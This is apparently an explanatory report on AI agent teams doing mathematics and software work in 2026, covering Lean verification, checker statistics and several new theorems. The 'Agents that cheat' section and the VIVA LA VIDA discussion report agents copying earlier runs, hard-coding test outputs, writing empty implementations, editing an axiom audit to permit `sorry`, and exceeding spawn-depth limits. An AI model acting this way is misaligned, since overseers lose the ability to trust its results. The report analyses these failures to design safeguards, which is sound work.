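-- 3. Also assumes the hardest part of the proof
theorem assumed (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) (h16 : 16 ∣ n^5 - n) :
    240 ∣ n^5 - n
```

All three theorems are true, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of any of them. But no odd number is a multiple of 4, so the second theorem applies to no numbers. The third assumes that 16 divides *n*⁵ − *n* instead of proving it. In research mathematics, extra assumptions like these can be hard to spot among dozens of legitimate ones.

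The definitions need checking too. If a file contained its own faulty definition of "odd", the first theorem would look right but mean something else. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes instructions for an AI auditor that looks for such errors in statements from a leading journal. Under these instructions, the auditor reports any disproof and any proof that is simpler than it should be. If the main theorem of a long paper has a ten-line proof in Lean, the Lean version is probably a weaker statement.

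AI review of statements isn't enough by itself. *AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean project on the theory of machine learning, reports that three wrongly formalised statements passed several rounds of AI review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever more drastic rewrites, until a person found counterexamples. Those failures were a warning that the statements were false, but there is no such warning when a statement is true but too weak, because the proof succeeds. For this reason, *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) counts a faithful statement with an unfinished proof as progress, and requires agents to undo a finished proof of an unfaithful one.

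People must also confirm that the proof adds no unproved assumptions. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and then use the claim as if it were proved, giving only a warning. An author can also declare a new axiom. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes a screen that rejects both, along with other declarations that could hide an assumption. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, even indirectly.

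That list wouldn't reveal the problem with the third theorem above, because the theorem's extra assumption is part of its statement, not an axiom. The same gap appeared in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), a project to formalise a result in quantum complexity theory. At one stage the project turned an unproved premise into an explicit assumption of the theorem, and relied on other checks and mathematical review to track it. 雷峰网 reports that the Lean proof of the three-dimensional Hadwiger conjecture has 13,725 lines and no unproved steps, which rules out placeholders but doesn't show that the Lean statement matches the conjecture.

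The Long Proof pattern writes proofs in prose, so translating one into Lean is a separate job. If nobody has done this, the evidence that the proof is correct is the opinion of the agents and people who have read it.

### Forty attempts and two checkers

Even a good checker can accept more wrong answers than right ones when most attempts are wrong. Suppose a team makes 40 attempts at a hard problem and two are right. A checker accepts 90% of right answers and only 5% of wrong ones. On average it accepts 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 right answers and 0.05 × 38 = 1.9 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

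If an answer must pass two such checkers whose mistakes are independent, the expected number of right answers that pass falls a little, to 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 ≈ 1.6. The expected number of wrong ones falls to 0.05 × 0.05 × 38 ≈ 0.1.

| Checks | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 38 | 5% |
| One checker | 1.8 | 1.9 | 49% |
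| Two independent checkers | 1.6 | 0.1 | 94% |
| Two checkers that share half their blind spots | 1.6 | 1.0 | 62% |
| Two checkers that share all their blind spots | 1.8 | 1.9 | 49% |

The last row describes two copies of a model that always reach the same verdict. For example, both might miss that a theorem was used without one of its conditions. If the 1.9 wrong answers that got past the first copy contain that mistake, they also get past the second, so the extra check catches none of them. Real checkers fall between fully independent and always agreeing. When they share half their blind spots, the second check catches only about half as many wrong answers as an independent one would, because the shared errors pass both checks.

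Approval is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the problem is harder. If only 1 in 100 attempts is right, the single checker accepts about 0.4 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Repeated revision has a similar effect. If a team revises a hopeless proof ten times and each version has an independent 5% chance of fooling the checker, there is about a 40% chance that at least one version passes. A team that keeps revising until its critics approve will therefore tend to end up with errors its critics can't detect.

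Adding more checkers isn't a full solution either. If ten independent checkers must all approve an answer, and each accepts 90% of right answers, only 35% of right answers pass. The Long Proof pattern limits this loss by rejecting a proof only for a concrete fatal error, so one reviewer's vague doubt shouldn't be enough.

Lin and colleagues have some evidence that a different model makes a better checker. On TCS-Bench, they had one proof of each theorem from Gemini 3.1 Pro and one from Gemini 3.7 Flash, and could submit only one of the two. When they used the Pro run's internal verifier to choose, 64.7% of the submitted proofs were correct. When they instead had Flash write eight critiques of each Pro proof, the figure rose to 71.0%. They submitted the Pro proof if at least five critiques approved it, and the Flash proof otherwise.

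The choice between the two proofs mattered only when exactly one was right, which happened for about 137 theorems, based on the published percentages. Using the Pro verifier to choose gave the right proof for about 99 of these, and using the Flash critiques gave it for about 118. Part of the difference may be because the Pro run had already had a chance to fix the errors its own verifier could detect. The automated grader used for these figures was more than 90% accurate on 100 expert-labelled proofs, but its developers had also tuned its prompt on those proofs, so it may be less accurate on others.

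### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a check without doing the work. When Google's agents first got the operating system to build from end to end, in May, they finished suspiciously quickly. Google's staff had forgotten to clear the conversations from earlier runs, and the agents had been consulting them. Tests of the operating system would not have revealed this, because copied code can work. Google added safeguards against cheating before the run it presented.

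The Auditor looks mainly for two other tricks, which Google attributes to language models' tendency to take shortcuts on hard tasks. One is hard-coding a test's expected output. For example, a function that should give the weekday of any date could always return "Tuesday" and pass if the only test uses May 19, 2026, which is a Tuesday. The other is writing an empty implementation, which looks complete from outside but does nothing. A function for saving files could report success without writing anything, and pass a test that checks only for the success message.

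The Auditor looks for such code using static analysis, which means examining the code without running it. This is separate from any check of whether the code is correct. A weekday function that ignores the date is easy to find this way. A table with the right answers for fifty dates is harder to identify as cheating, since legitimate programs contain tables too. It is also hard to tell from the finished code where an agent found it. The later Auditor can read the record of what agents did, which should help with that if the record includes the files they opened.

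According to 雷峰网, the later version of /teamwork has three verification modes, which differ in how much code reuse they allow. Development allows ordinary reuse, Demo restricts the use of outside code for the central logic, and Benchmark requires an independent implementation and strict checks. A Worker is not allowed to meet the agreed conditions by editing the tests or submitting an empty implementation.

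A rule against editing tests is safer if the agents cannot break it. In the quantum-complexity project, an agent repairing code that had failed the automatic audit of axioms added `sorry` to the audit's list of permitted assumptions to make the check pass. Another audit caught the change 14 minutes later, and the list was restored and the missing lemma proved. The reliability of even a Lean proof therefore depends on how well the files that configure the check are protected. Cornelißen recommends making test files read-only, or making changes to them easy to spot in review. Google's Rewrite pattern follows the same principle by leaving the test suite unaltered.

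People outside Google could not repeat the Auditor's work on the operating system. In May, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues criticised Google for not releasing the run's code, prompts or logs. Google didn't report checking whether the agents' code resembled public code. It also didn't say how many runs had failed, or whether anyone had restarted or approved anything by hand during the successful one. Rabanser and colleagues still counted the run as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck, though that conclusion depends on trusting Google's account.

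### The "Viva La Vida" study

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) examines what happens when the checkers themselves malfunction. It studies a multi-agent proof system that the three built at Berkeley, unrelated to Google's, and whose every model call they recorded. The system worked on an open problem in which two people exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them. Mathematicians know a method that still gets the message across when 3/5 of the bits are erased, and know that no method can when 2/3 are. The system had to find the exact limit. It had no proof checker to fall back on, so models judged everything.

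The system worked in four steps:

1. A prover agent, which could start helpers, wrote an attempt.
2. A coordinator decided only whether the attempt claimed to be a complete proof.
3. If it did, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed it, and all three had to approve.
4. An extractor took lemmas from both the attempts and the reviews, and stored them in a library for later provers.

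Xu and colleagues ran it three times, with a different model as the prover each time. The runs took 187 hours and cost $5,694 in total. The provers made 37 attempts, of which 12 claimed to be complete. The reviewers approved none of them unanimously, which looks like sensible caution about an open problem.

The reviewers could hardly have approved any proof, because in 10 of the 12 cases the Claude reviewer had returned either an API error or a response that the software could not read. The software stored each failure as a rejection, and one rejection was enough to block a proof. The runs finished normally, and the operators got no warning that a correct proof would have failed too. Xu and colleagues suspect a problem in reading Claude's output, but they had not found the cause.

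In three of the 12 cases, Gemini approved an attempt that GPT-5.4 rejected. Each attempt claimed that the limit was exactly 2/3, and a system with Gemini as its only reviewer would have announced a solution three times. Claude's reviewer was working in only two of the 12, so in at least one of the three cases, only GPT-5.4's reviewer raised a real objection. Ten of the 12 attempts came from the run in which Gemini was also the prover, so Gemini approved its own model's work at least once. But no expert examined the three attempts, and Xu and colleagues can't say how much of the protection came from using a second model and how much from having a second review.

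The library could also mislead later provers by storing reviewers' comments without their context. Of the 93 lemmas added during the runs, 24 came from reviews, all of rejected attempts. One stored lemma reads "Balancing p with ½ − ⅛p gives p = 4/9, not 5/8". The reviewer was correcting the arithmetic in a faulty proof, but a later prover could take the correction for an established fact about the problem. The extractor handled bad proofs well, taking an average of 0.25 lemmas from deliberately fabricated attempts and 3.82 from genuine ones, but nobody had designed a similar defence against misleading material in reviews.

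These lemmas reached the provers. Of the 1,469 answers the library gave them, 174 cited at least one lemma from a review. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether this made the later proofs worse, and some of the lemmas were true but useless. The percentages come from three runs on one problem, so they are weak evidence about other systems, although the same mechanisms could occur in many of them.

Google's Long Proof pattern guards against some of these failures. It counts a crashed test program as missing evidence, and the final review depends on whether reviewers find concrete faults, not on a unanimous vote, so an empty review shouldn't block a proof. But if several reviewers crash and the software ignores them, a proof may pass with fewer checks than intended. Lin and colleagues do not explain how their software handles a reviewer that returns nothing.

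The wrong approvals are a more direct concern because Lin and colleagues also relied mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their system has more critics and reviews, but many of these can miss the same errors.

The Long Proof pattern's knowledge directory also draws on critics' reports but, unlike the Berkeley library, keeps failed approaches separate from lemmas. This should prevent a correction from being treated as a lemma if the curator files it properly. Lin and colleagues don't report how often the curator makes mistakes.

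Xu and colleagues also found that a limit can fail silently when the model changes. They allowed provers to start other provers to a depth of at most 5. The limit held with GPT-5.4, but the chain reached a depth of 8 with Claude and 108 with Gemini, and nothing in the output revealed it. Google's teams rely on similar limits, such as the number of agents an Orchestrator may start before it hands over, and Google has changed the models behind /teamwork several times since May. A limit that worked with Gemini 3.5 Flash therefore needs testing again with Gemini 4 Argon.

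## Which open problems did the teams solve by August 2026?

In August 2026 Google credited its agents with solving seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Five of the results were new theorems. The sixth was a pair of proofs about a Donald Knuth puzzle that other companies' models had already settled, and the seventh was a rediscovery of an OpenAI result. Google (2026) named only four of them in its August 31 post, but Lin and colleagues describe seven results in their paper on Stellar Colosseum, the method behind the Long Proof pattern.

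| Problem | What Google's system contributed | Who or what checked it | Was it new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coresets | Proof that a much smaller sample of the data is enough | The authors | Yes |
| Single-vector embeddings | Proof that they need far more dimensions than the earlier bound showed | The authors | Yes |
| Hadamard quantization | A simpler method with a better guarantee | The authors | Yes |
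| Sparse optimization | Proof of a conjectured limit, under an unproved assumption | The authors | Yes |
| Prefix-matrix factorization | A nearly exact lower bound | The authors; two other groups proved stronger bounds | Yes, but soon overtaken |
| Knuth's cycles, even case | Proofs for two simple rules | Lean, according to Google | The proofs were, but the problem already had a solution |
| Unit distances | A 22-page draft | No reported check | No |

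The Google researchers who ran the system also checked the proofs of the five theorems. They know these problems well. David Woodruff, for example, co-wrote the coreset result that the new one improves, and Rajesh Jayaram had proved the earlier embedding bound. Their approval is better evidence than a critic agent's, but it isn't an independent review. Google's August post mentions Lean only for Knuth's cycles.

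Most of the results concern bounds. An upper bound is a guarantee that some method needs no more than a certain amount of data, memory or noise, and a lower bound is a proof that every method needs at least a certain amount. The formulas below leave out constants and most logarithmic factors, so they show only how fast a quantity grows.

### Coresets: fitting a surface to fewer points

Suppose a scientist has a million measurements with thousands of coordinates each, and wants to find the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface closest to them. One way to measure the fit is to raise each point's distance from the surface to a power *p* and add up the results. For *p* = 2, finding the best surface is principal component analysis, which computers do quickly, but for other powers the problem is generally hard. A coreset is a small weighted sample of the points whose weighted total is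 almost the same as the full data's total for every such surface, so the scientist can run a slow method on the sample instead.

In 2025 Woodruff and Taisuke Yasuda showed how to build coresets whose size depends on neither the number of points nor the number of coordinates. Their coresets contain about *k*/*ε*^(4/*p*) points for *p* below 2 and *k*^(*p*/2)/*ε*^*p* for *p* above 2, where *k* is the dimension of the surface and *ε* is the allowed relative error. *Nearly Optimal Strong Coresets for ℓₚ Subspace Approximation* (Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff, 2026) reduces the dependence on the error to 1/*ε*² in both cases. With an allowed error of 10%, the error factor falls from 10,000 to 100 for both *p* = 1 and *p* = 4.

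For *p* above 2, they keep the old sampling rule and count its output more carefully. The algorithm works in rounds, and in each round it keeps a row of the data with a probability that depends on how much the row matters. The formula for this probability divides by a small number *α*, roughly *ε*², and then caps the result at 1. The earlier analysis applied the cap first and divided by *α* afterwards, so it could count a row that the algorithm was certain to keep as 1/*α* rows. The new analysis leaves *α* inside the cap. For *p* = 4, the number of rows *N* at which the rounds stop shrinking the sample changes as follows:

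```
old:  N = (k/α)  · √N    so    N = k²/α²  =  k²/ε⁴
new:  N = (k/√α) · √N    so    N = k²/α   =  k²/ε²
```

For *p* below 2, the new sample size matches the known minimum, up to logarithmic factors and under a mild condition on *k*. For *p* above 2, there is still a gap between the new sample size and the best lower bound. With *p* = 4, *k* = 10 and *ε* = 0.1, the formulas give 10,000 points for the new method and 2,000 for the lower bound.

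In the Colosseum paper, Lin and colleagues credit their system only with the initial proof for *p* above 2. In the acknowledgements of the coreset paper, they add that the proof for *p* below 2, the half of the theorem that matches the known minimum, used their own work and an agent set-up running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Gemini.

### Embeddings: replacing many vectors with one

Many search engines turn each document into one vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. They rank documents by the inner product of this vector and the query's vector, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Some newer systems keep a vector for each word or part of a word, so each document has a set of up to *m* vectors. They score each query vector against its best match in the set, which is more fine-grained but slower. A single longer vector per document would be convenient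 if it could reproduce the best-match scores to within a small error *ε*, and the open question was how long it would have to be.

The MUVERA method needs a length of about *m* raised to a power that grows like 1/*ε*². Jayaram had proved that the power must grow at least like 1/*ε*. *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (Jayaram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) raises this lower bound to 1/*ε*^(2−2*δ*), where *δ* can be any fixed positive number. If the allowed error becomes ten times smaller, the power grows tenfold in the old bound, about 79-fold in the new bound with *δ* = 0.05, and a hundredfold for MUVERA. The new bound therefore leaves little room for a method that scales better than MUVERA.

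The proof uses the table of scores for every query and document. If the vectors have length *D*, the table has rank at most *D*, which means that all its rows can be built from *D* basic ones. So it is enough to find queries and documents whose scores no low-rank table can approximate. Jayaram had based his table on NAND, a simple logical function that polynomials of fairly low degree can approximate. The new proof uses logical functions that require a much higher degree, which another researcher, Sherstov, had constructed.

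The functions and the method for turning degree into rank already existed. The new step was to reproduce such a function exactly with vectors of length 1. Documents that didn't match a query could have any score below that of a match, but the method requires exactly two possible scores. Adding a dummy vector to every document solves this by giving all non-matching documents the same score.

The limit holds even for someone who designs the vectors after seeing all the data. But it applies to documents constructed to be difficult, and much shorter vectors may be enough for ordinary documents.

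### Hadamard quantization: rounding without a second stage

Quantizing a vector means storing each coordinate in a few bits. If a program rounds 0.3 to the nearest whole number, it gets 0 every time, so the result is always too low. If it adds a random number between 0 and 1, called a dither, and then rounds down, it gets 1 with 30% probability and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.3.

Earlier in 2026, Feng and colleagues combined dithering with a randomized Hadamard transform, a fast operation that mixes the coordinates before rounding. They used one dither for the whole vector, so the errors in different coordinates could add up and make an inner product inaccurate. Their method for inner products therefore transformed and rounded the leftover error in a second stage.

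Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff (2026), in *Pairwise-Independent Dithering for Single-Stage Hadamard Quantization*, remove that stage by giving each coordinate its own dither. They draw two random numbers, *V*₀ and *V*₁, and give coordinate *i* the fractional part of *V*₀ + *iV*₁. Any two of these dithers are independent, although the whole set is not. Pairs are all that matters here, as a case with two errors shows:

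(*e*₁ + *e*₂)² = *e*₁² + *e*₂² + 2*e*₁*e*₂

The errors are independent and average zero, so the last term also averages zero. More coordinates add more such terms, but each still involves only two errors.

For a query vector of length 1 and a vector with *d* coordinates at *b* bits each, the average squared error is at most a constant times 1/(*d* · 4^*b*). The new proof cuts the constant from about 48.37 to 8.16 when *b* is large. It also saves space, since a vector with 1,024 coordinates at 4 bits each takes 4,096 bits, whereas the guarantee for the two-stage method allows about 7,900.

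The factor of 5.93 compares two guarantees, not two measured errors. The old method may do much better than its guarantee, in which case a program would gain less than that factor by switching to the new one. The theorem is about vectors in general, although Google's post calls the result "provable LLM quantization". Lin and colleagues list compressing models as one of several uses.

### Sparse optimization: a limit on fast algorithms

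A researcher who predicts a disease from thousands of gene measurements may want a formula that uses only ten of them. Finding the best ten is hard, so fast algorithms use more. The number depends on the restricted condition number *κ*, which is large when some measurements nearly duplicate others. If the ideal number of measurements is *k*, the best fast algorithms are guaranteed to find a formula that uses about *k* × *κ*.

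Kyriakos Axiotis and Maxim Sviridenko, who found the first algorithm with this guarantee, conjectured in 2021 that no fast algorithm could replace *κ* with a smaller power, such as its square root. For *k* = 10 and *κ* = 100, using the square root would reduce the number of measurements from 1,000 to 100.

*The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares* (Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff, 2026) proves the conjectured limit for least squares, the common kind of fitting that minimises squared errors. The restriction to least squares is not severe, because an algorithm for the general problem would have to handle least squares too. The more serious restriction is that the proof relies on a version of the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, no fast algorithm can reliably distinguish two kinds of network: one that contains a nearly isolated group of a given size, and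 one in which every group of that size sends almost all its connections outside.

The proof turns a network into a fitting problem with one unknown value per node. Each connection adds a penalty if its two ends have different values, and each node adds a penalty that pushes its value above zero. If the network contains a nearly isolated group of *k* nodes, giving those nodes the same value and all others zero produces a good fit. If the network has no such group, no choice of *k* nodes, or of somewhat more than *k*, fits as well. An algorithm that beat the conjectured limit could therefore tell the two kinds of network apart, which the hypothesis rules out.

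The difficult step is handling the larger groups, because the hypothesis describes only groups of exactly *k* nodes. Lin and colleagues split any larger group into a tightly connected core and a remainder with mostly outside connections, then use the hypothesis to show that the core must be small. If someone disproved the hypothesis, the conjecture would be open again.

### Prefix-matrix factorization: the cost of running totals

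An agency that publishes a running count of patients every day may add random noise to protect individuals. Adding separate noise to each day's number makes the total less accurate over time. A better method adds noise to sums over blocks of days and combines a few blocks for each total. For example, the total for the first seven days is the sum of the noisy counts for days 1–4, days 5–6 and day 7.

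This method writes the matrix *Q*, which turns daily numbers into running totals, as a product *AB*, where *B* computes the block sums and *A* combines them. The length of the longest row of *A* times the largest column sum of *B*, ignoring minus signs, determines how much noise this kind of method needs. This number also appears in memory bounds for programs that process long streams of data. For a million days, it is 1,000 when noise is added to each day separately and at most about 96 with the block method.

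The block method's error grows like (log *n*)^1.5 for *n* days, and nobody knew whether another factorization could do better. As of July, the best general lower bound was of order log *n*, according to *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization* (2026). In August, *A Near-Optimal Lower Bound for Prefix-Matrix Factorizations* (Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff, 2026) raised it to (log *n*)^1.5 divided by (log log *n*)^1.5. The remaining factor of (log log *n*)^1.5 is about 9 for a million days, using base-2 logarithms.

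Two other groups soon improved the bound. Google's researchers shared their result with Bulanek and colleagues, who then reduced the leftover factor to log log *n* with a different proof. An AI system developed at UCLA produced the entire proof, and the group rewrote it for publication. Bhowmik and Hasan, working at the same time, removed the leftover factor completely, showing that the block method is optimal up to a constant.

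The prefix-matrix bound is the best supported of the five theorems because each of the stronger results implies it. But Google's system didn't give the final answer.

### Knuth's cycles

Knuth came across his problem while writing about cycles for a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. It concerns the points *ijk* whose three coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to *m* − 1. Three arcs (one-way links) leave each point, each raising a different coordinate by 1. A coordinate that has reached *m* − 1 goes back to 0. The task is to divide the arcs into three cycles that each visit every point exactly once. For *m* = 3 there are 27 points and 81 arcs, so each cycle has 27 arcs.

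Putting all the arcs that raise *i* into one group doesn't work, because they form nine small loops, such as the one from 000 to 100 to 200 and back to 000. A solution therefore has to change direction at the right points, without using any arc twice.

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found a rule that works for every odd *m*. It depends on *s*, the remainder when *i* + *j* + *k* is divided by *m*. The last three columns show which coordinate each cycle raises next:

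| Value of *s* | Condition | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *j* = *m* − 1 | *i* | *j* | *k* |
| 0 | any other *j* | *k* | *j* | *i* |
| 1 to *m* − 2 | *i* = *m* − 1 | *k* | *i* | *j* |
| 1 to *m* − 2 | any other *i* | *j* | *i* | *k* |
| *m* − 1 | *i* = 0 | *k* | *j* | *i* |
| *m* − 1 | any other *i* | *j* | *k* | *i* |

Every row contains *i*, *j* and *k* once, so the three cycles never compete for an arc. For *m* = 3 the rule gives the three cycles below. Each column shows one cycle, three points to a line, and each cycle returns to 000 after its last point:

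```
Cycle 1        Cycle 2        Cycle 3

000 001 011    000 010 110    000 100 101
012 010 020    111 121 221    201 001 002
021 121 101    222 202 002    102 202 212
111 112 122    012 022 122    012 112 110
102 100 110    120 100 200    210 010 011
120 220 221    201 211 011    111 211 221
201 202 200    021 001 101    021 022 020
210 211 212    102 112 212    120 121 122
222 022 002    210 220 020    222 220 200
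```

In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) reports that he had solved only the case *m* = 3. His friend Filip Stappers used a computer to find solutions for every *m* from 4 to 16, then gave the general problem to Claude. The model found its rule in about an hour, on the 31st attempt. Stappers had to restart it after errors and kept reminding it to write down its progress. He then tested the rule for all odd *m* up to 101. Knuth wrote the proof, and Kim Morrison had formalised it in Lean by March 4.

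The proof also shows why even numbers are harder. Cycle 1 changes *i* only when *s* = 0 and *j* = *m* − 1, so it has to visit all the points with *i* = 0 in one stretch. In that stretch, *s* returns to 0 every *m* steps, and *k* is 2 higher each time. For *m* = 5, *k* takes the values 3, 0, 2, 4 and 1, which is all of them. For *m* = 6, it takes only 3, 5 and 1, so the path leaves *i* = 0 with half of those points unvisited.

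Claude got stuck on even *m*, but on March 4 Ho Boon Suan reported that a program written by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex produced solutions for even *m* from 8 upwards. He had tested it for every even number up to 200 and some up to 2,000. GPT-5.4 Pro then proved that the program's rule always works. The 14-page paper, *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude's Cycles* (2026), lists GPT-5.4 Pro as its only author.

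That proof relies on a simplification that also works for odd *m*. Every arc raises *s* by 1, so a path returns to *s* = 0 every *m* steps. It is therefore enough to show that the jumps from one point with *s* = 0 to the next reach all *m*² such points before repeating. The rule for these jumps is called a return map. *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus*, a separate paper from March 2026, also uses return maps.

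Stappers already had solutions for *m* = 4 and *m* = 6, and no solution exists for *m* = 2, so the question of which *m* have a solution was settled by March 6. Knuth added to his note that the even case was "no longer in doubt".

The GPT-5.3-Codex rule was complicated. Keston Aquino-Michaels, working with GPT and Claude agents, found a much simpler one and checked it by computer up to *m* = 2,000, but had no proof that it worked for every even *m*. Lin and colleagues report that Google's system then wrote a 46-page proof for Aquino-Michaels's rule and a 75-page proof for a second simple rule, which Google's researchers introduced. They credit Gemini with the proofs, but don't say whether it also found the second rule.

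The simple rules are short to write down, but their proofs are much longer than the complicated rule's. The simple rules have several exceptions at the edges of the grid, and a proof must show how these exceptions interact for every even *m*.

Google lists this result as "Knuth's Cycles Conjecture (verified in Lean with 40+ page proofs)" but doesn't specify whether Lean checked one rule or both. Lin and colleagues' Colosseum paper, published in September, still calls the documents "proof drafts" and doesn't mention Lean. A Lean proof would be particularly convincing here because the statement needs only whole numbers, remainders and cycles, which leaves little room for a faulty definition. It would still be a new proof about a problem that had been solved about six months before Google described it as open.

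### The Erdős unit distance problem

Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs. Moving them into a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles gives five.

For large *n*, a grid gives many unit pairs if its spacing is chosen carefully. In a grid of whole-number points, a point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five makes these distances 1, so there are about six unit pairs for every point. With better choices of distance, the number of pairs per point keeps rising as the grid grows, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives substantially more pairs, meaning that the number of pairs never grows like *n*^(1+*δ*) for any fixed *δ* above zero.

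An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in 2026 by finding a counterexample. Nine mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers, then simplified and verified the argument. They confirmed that for some fixed *δ* > 0 and infinitely many *n*, some arrangement has at least *n*^(1+*δ*) unit pairs.

Lin and colleagues then ran Colosseum on the problem, using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. It produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. Both use algebraic number theory, a surprising tool for a question about distances in a plane. The draft also aims for an explicit value of the exponent. Lin and colleagues don't report that anyone has verified the draft, and describe it only as "pursuing" the bound.

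If the rediscovery was independent, it suggests that a publicly available model in a good team can find an idea that OpenAI needed an internal model to find. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up the answer. They are also unlikely to have learned it in training, because Google already treated Gemini 3.1 Pro as an older model in May, when the mathematicians posted their paper.

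However, the people who set up the run knew that the conjecture was false. This is a large hint, because a mathematician who didn't know it could spend years trying to prove the conjecture. The agents may also have been told which direction to work in, since the draft's title includes the phrase "constructive lower bound", but the Colosseum paper doesn't include the wording of the task.

### Which model found them?

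Lin and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro for the research problems and mention Gemini 3.7 Flash only in connection with the TCS-Bench test. Google's short post instead credited Flash paired with a team of agents. According to press coverage of a longer Google post from August 27, Gemini 3.1 Pro found all seven results and Flash later reproduced three, so the short post probably merged the original work with the reproductions. The reproductions are less impressive if Flash's agents could read the original papers, most of which were online by the end of August.

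Lin and colleagues obtained these results with Colosseum, an internal forerunner of the tool that customers use, before it became part of Teamwork, but Google's post attributes them to Teamwork.

In the papers on embeddings, quantization, sparse optimization and running totals, the researchers attribute the proof to a "fully automated" system. That description covers the search for a proof, but people chose the problems, checked the answers and edited the papers. Lin and colleagues call their results "selected" and don't report how many problems the system failed to solve, so we can't calculate a success rate from the seven results.

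## Who did what in the mathematical results since September 2026?

People contributed very different amounts to the three mathematical results that Google researchers published between September and November 2026. For a conjecture in information theory, mathematicians in Hong Kong supplied the strategy, and agents did most of the work of carrying it out. Researchers steered an agent interactively on Lehmer's problem, but they report hardly any steering on a covering problem in geometry. All three results fit Google Research's description of its work as a collaboration with human experts.

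### The most informative bit

Suppose *X* is a string of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A noisy channel flips each bit with probability *α*, independently of the others, and delivers the string *Y*. Someone who knows *X* may keep the answer to one yes-or-no question about it, *f*(*X*). Which answer shares the most information with *Y*? In 2013 Courtade and Kumar conjectured that no question beats simply asking for one of the bits:

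*I*(*f*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ 1 − *h*(*α*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the average amount by which seeing *Y* reduces uncertainty about the answer. The function *h*(*α*) = −*α* log₂ *α* − (1 − *α*) log₂(1 − *α*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an event with probability *α* occurs.

With *α* = 0.1, the uncertainty *h*(0.1) is 0.469, so a single bit of *X* shares 0.531 bits of information with *Y*. The majority of three bits does worse. If the three received bits agree, which happens a quarter of the time, the receiver can be 97.2% sure of the original majority, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.184 bits. If they split two to one, the receiver can be only 82.8% sure, and the uncertainty is 0.662 bits. The average is 0.543, which leaves 0.457 bits of information. Other questions do worse still:

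| Question about *X* | Information shared with *Y* when *α* = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Is the first bit 1? | 0.531 bits |
| Are most of the first three bits 1? | 0.457 bits |
| Are the first two bits both 1? | 0.397 bits |
| Do the first two bits differ? | 0.320 bits |

The conjecture is hardest to prove when there is little noise, because the differences between questions shrink. At *α* = 0.001, the first question in the table gives 0.989 bits and the last gives 0.979. A proof has to separate such values at every noise level and for strings of any length. Courtade and Kumar had checked functions of up to seven bits, and other mathematicians had proved the conjecture for high noise. In *Dictators are most informative*, Vu and Tran (2026) quote a 2022 monograph that ranks the conjecture among the most important open problems in information theory.

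### From strings of any length to four numbers

Chen and colleagues proved the conjecture with a method that three of them, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), had published in 2025. It follows the uncertainty about *f*(*X*) as the noise grows from zero. Without noise there is no uncertainty, and at *α* = 0.1 it has reached 0.469 bits for a single bit and 0.543 for the majority of three. If a function answers yes half the time, it is enough to show that its uncertainty grows at least as fast as a single bit's does from the same level. The argument has three steps:

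1. For each received string, take the probability that the answer is yes. The uncertainty grows at a rate given by adding up a cost for each pair of strings that differ in one bit. The more the two probabilities differ, the higher the cost.
2. Split the strings into two halves according to their last bit. The rate for the whole is the average of the rates for the halves, plus the cost of the pairs that straddle the split.
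3. Describe each half by two numbers, its average probability and its average uncertainty, and choose a formula that turns such a pair into a minimum rate. If the straddling pairs always cost enough to extend this minimum from the halves to the whole, it holds for strings of every length, by induction.

The condition in the third step, called a Bellman inequality, involves only four numbers, however long the strings are. In 2025 the CUHK mathematicians proposed a formula and showed that proving its Bellman inequality would settle the conjecture for functions that output yes for half of the strings. They could not prove the inequality.

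### How the work passed between people and agents

Adel Javanmard and David Woodruff at Google had also been working on the problem, and their team had named it in an earlier paper as one it was trying to solve with AI. Chen and colleagues describe what happened next:

1. Google's researchers ran Gemini in Stellar Colosseum, the system behind the Long Proof pattern. The agents found counterexamples to a generalised statement in an appendix to the 2025 paper. The paper's main conjecture survived, but the counterexamples showed that a proof would need stronger lower bounds on the cost.
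2. The Google team sent them to CUHK, whose mathematicians developed new lower bounds. These suggested that the method could still work, and the two groups began to collaborate formally.
3. The CUHK team supplied a formula for the general case, in which yes and no need not be equally likely. It takes the larger of two values, one from the 2025 formula and one from a formula that allows for the imbalance. This gave the group an overall strategy and a well-defined optimisation problem with 14 variables.
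4. The agents divided the possible values into regions and developed arguments and calculations for each.
5. Several AI models helped to write the proof in Lean, which checked it from end to end.

There are 14 variables because the optimal arrangement of straddling pairs may need five different pairs of probabilities (ten numbers) and five weights that add up to 1 (four free numbers). The finished proof uses lower bounds that depend only on the original four numbers, so it doesn't search this space directly.

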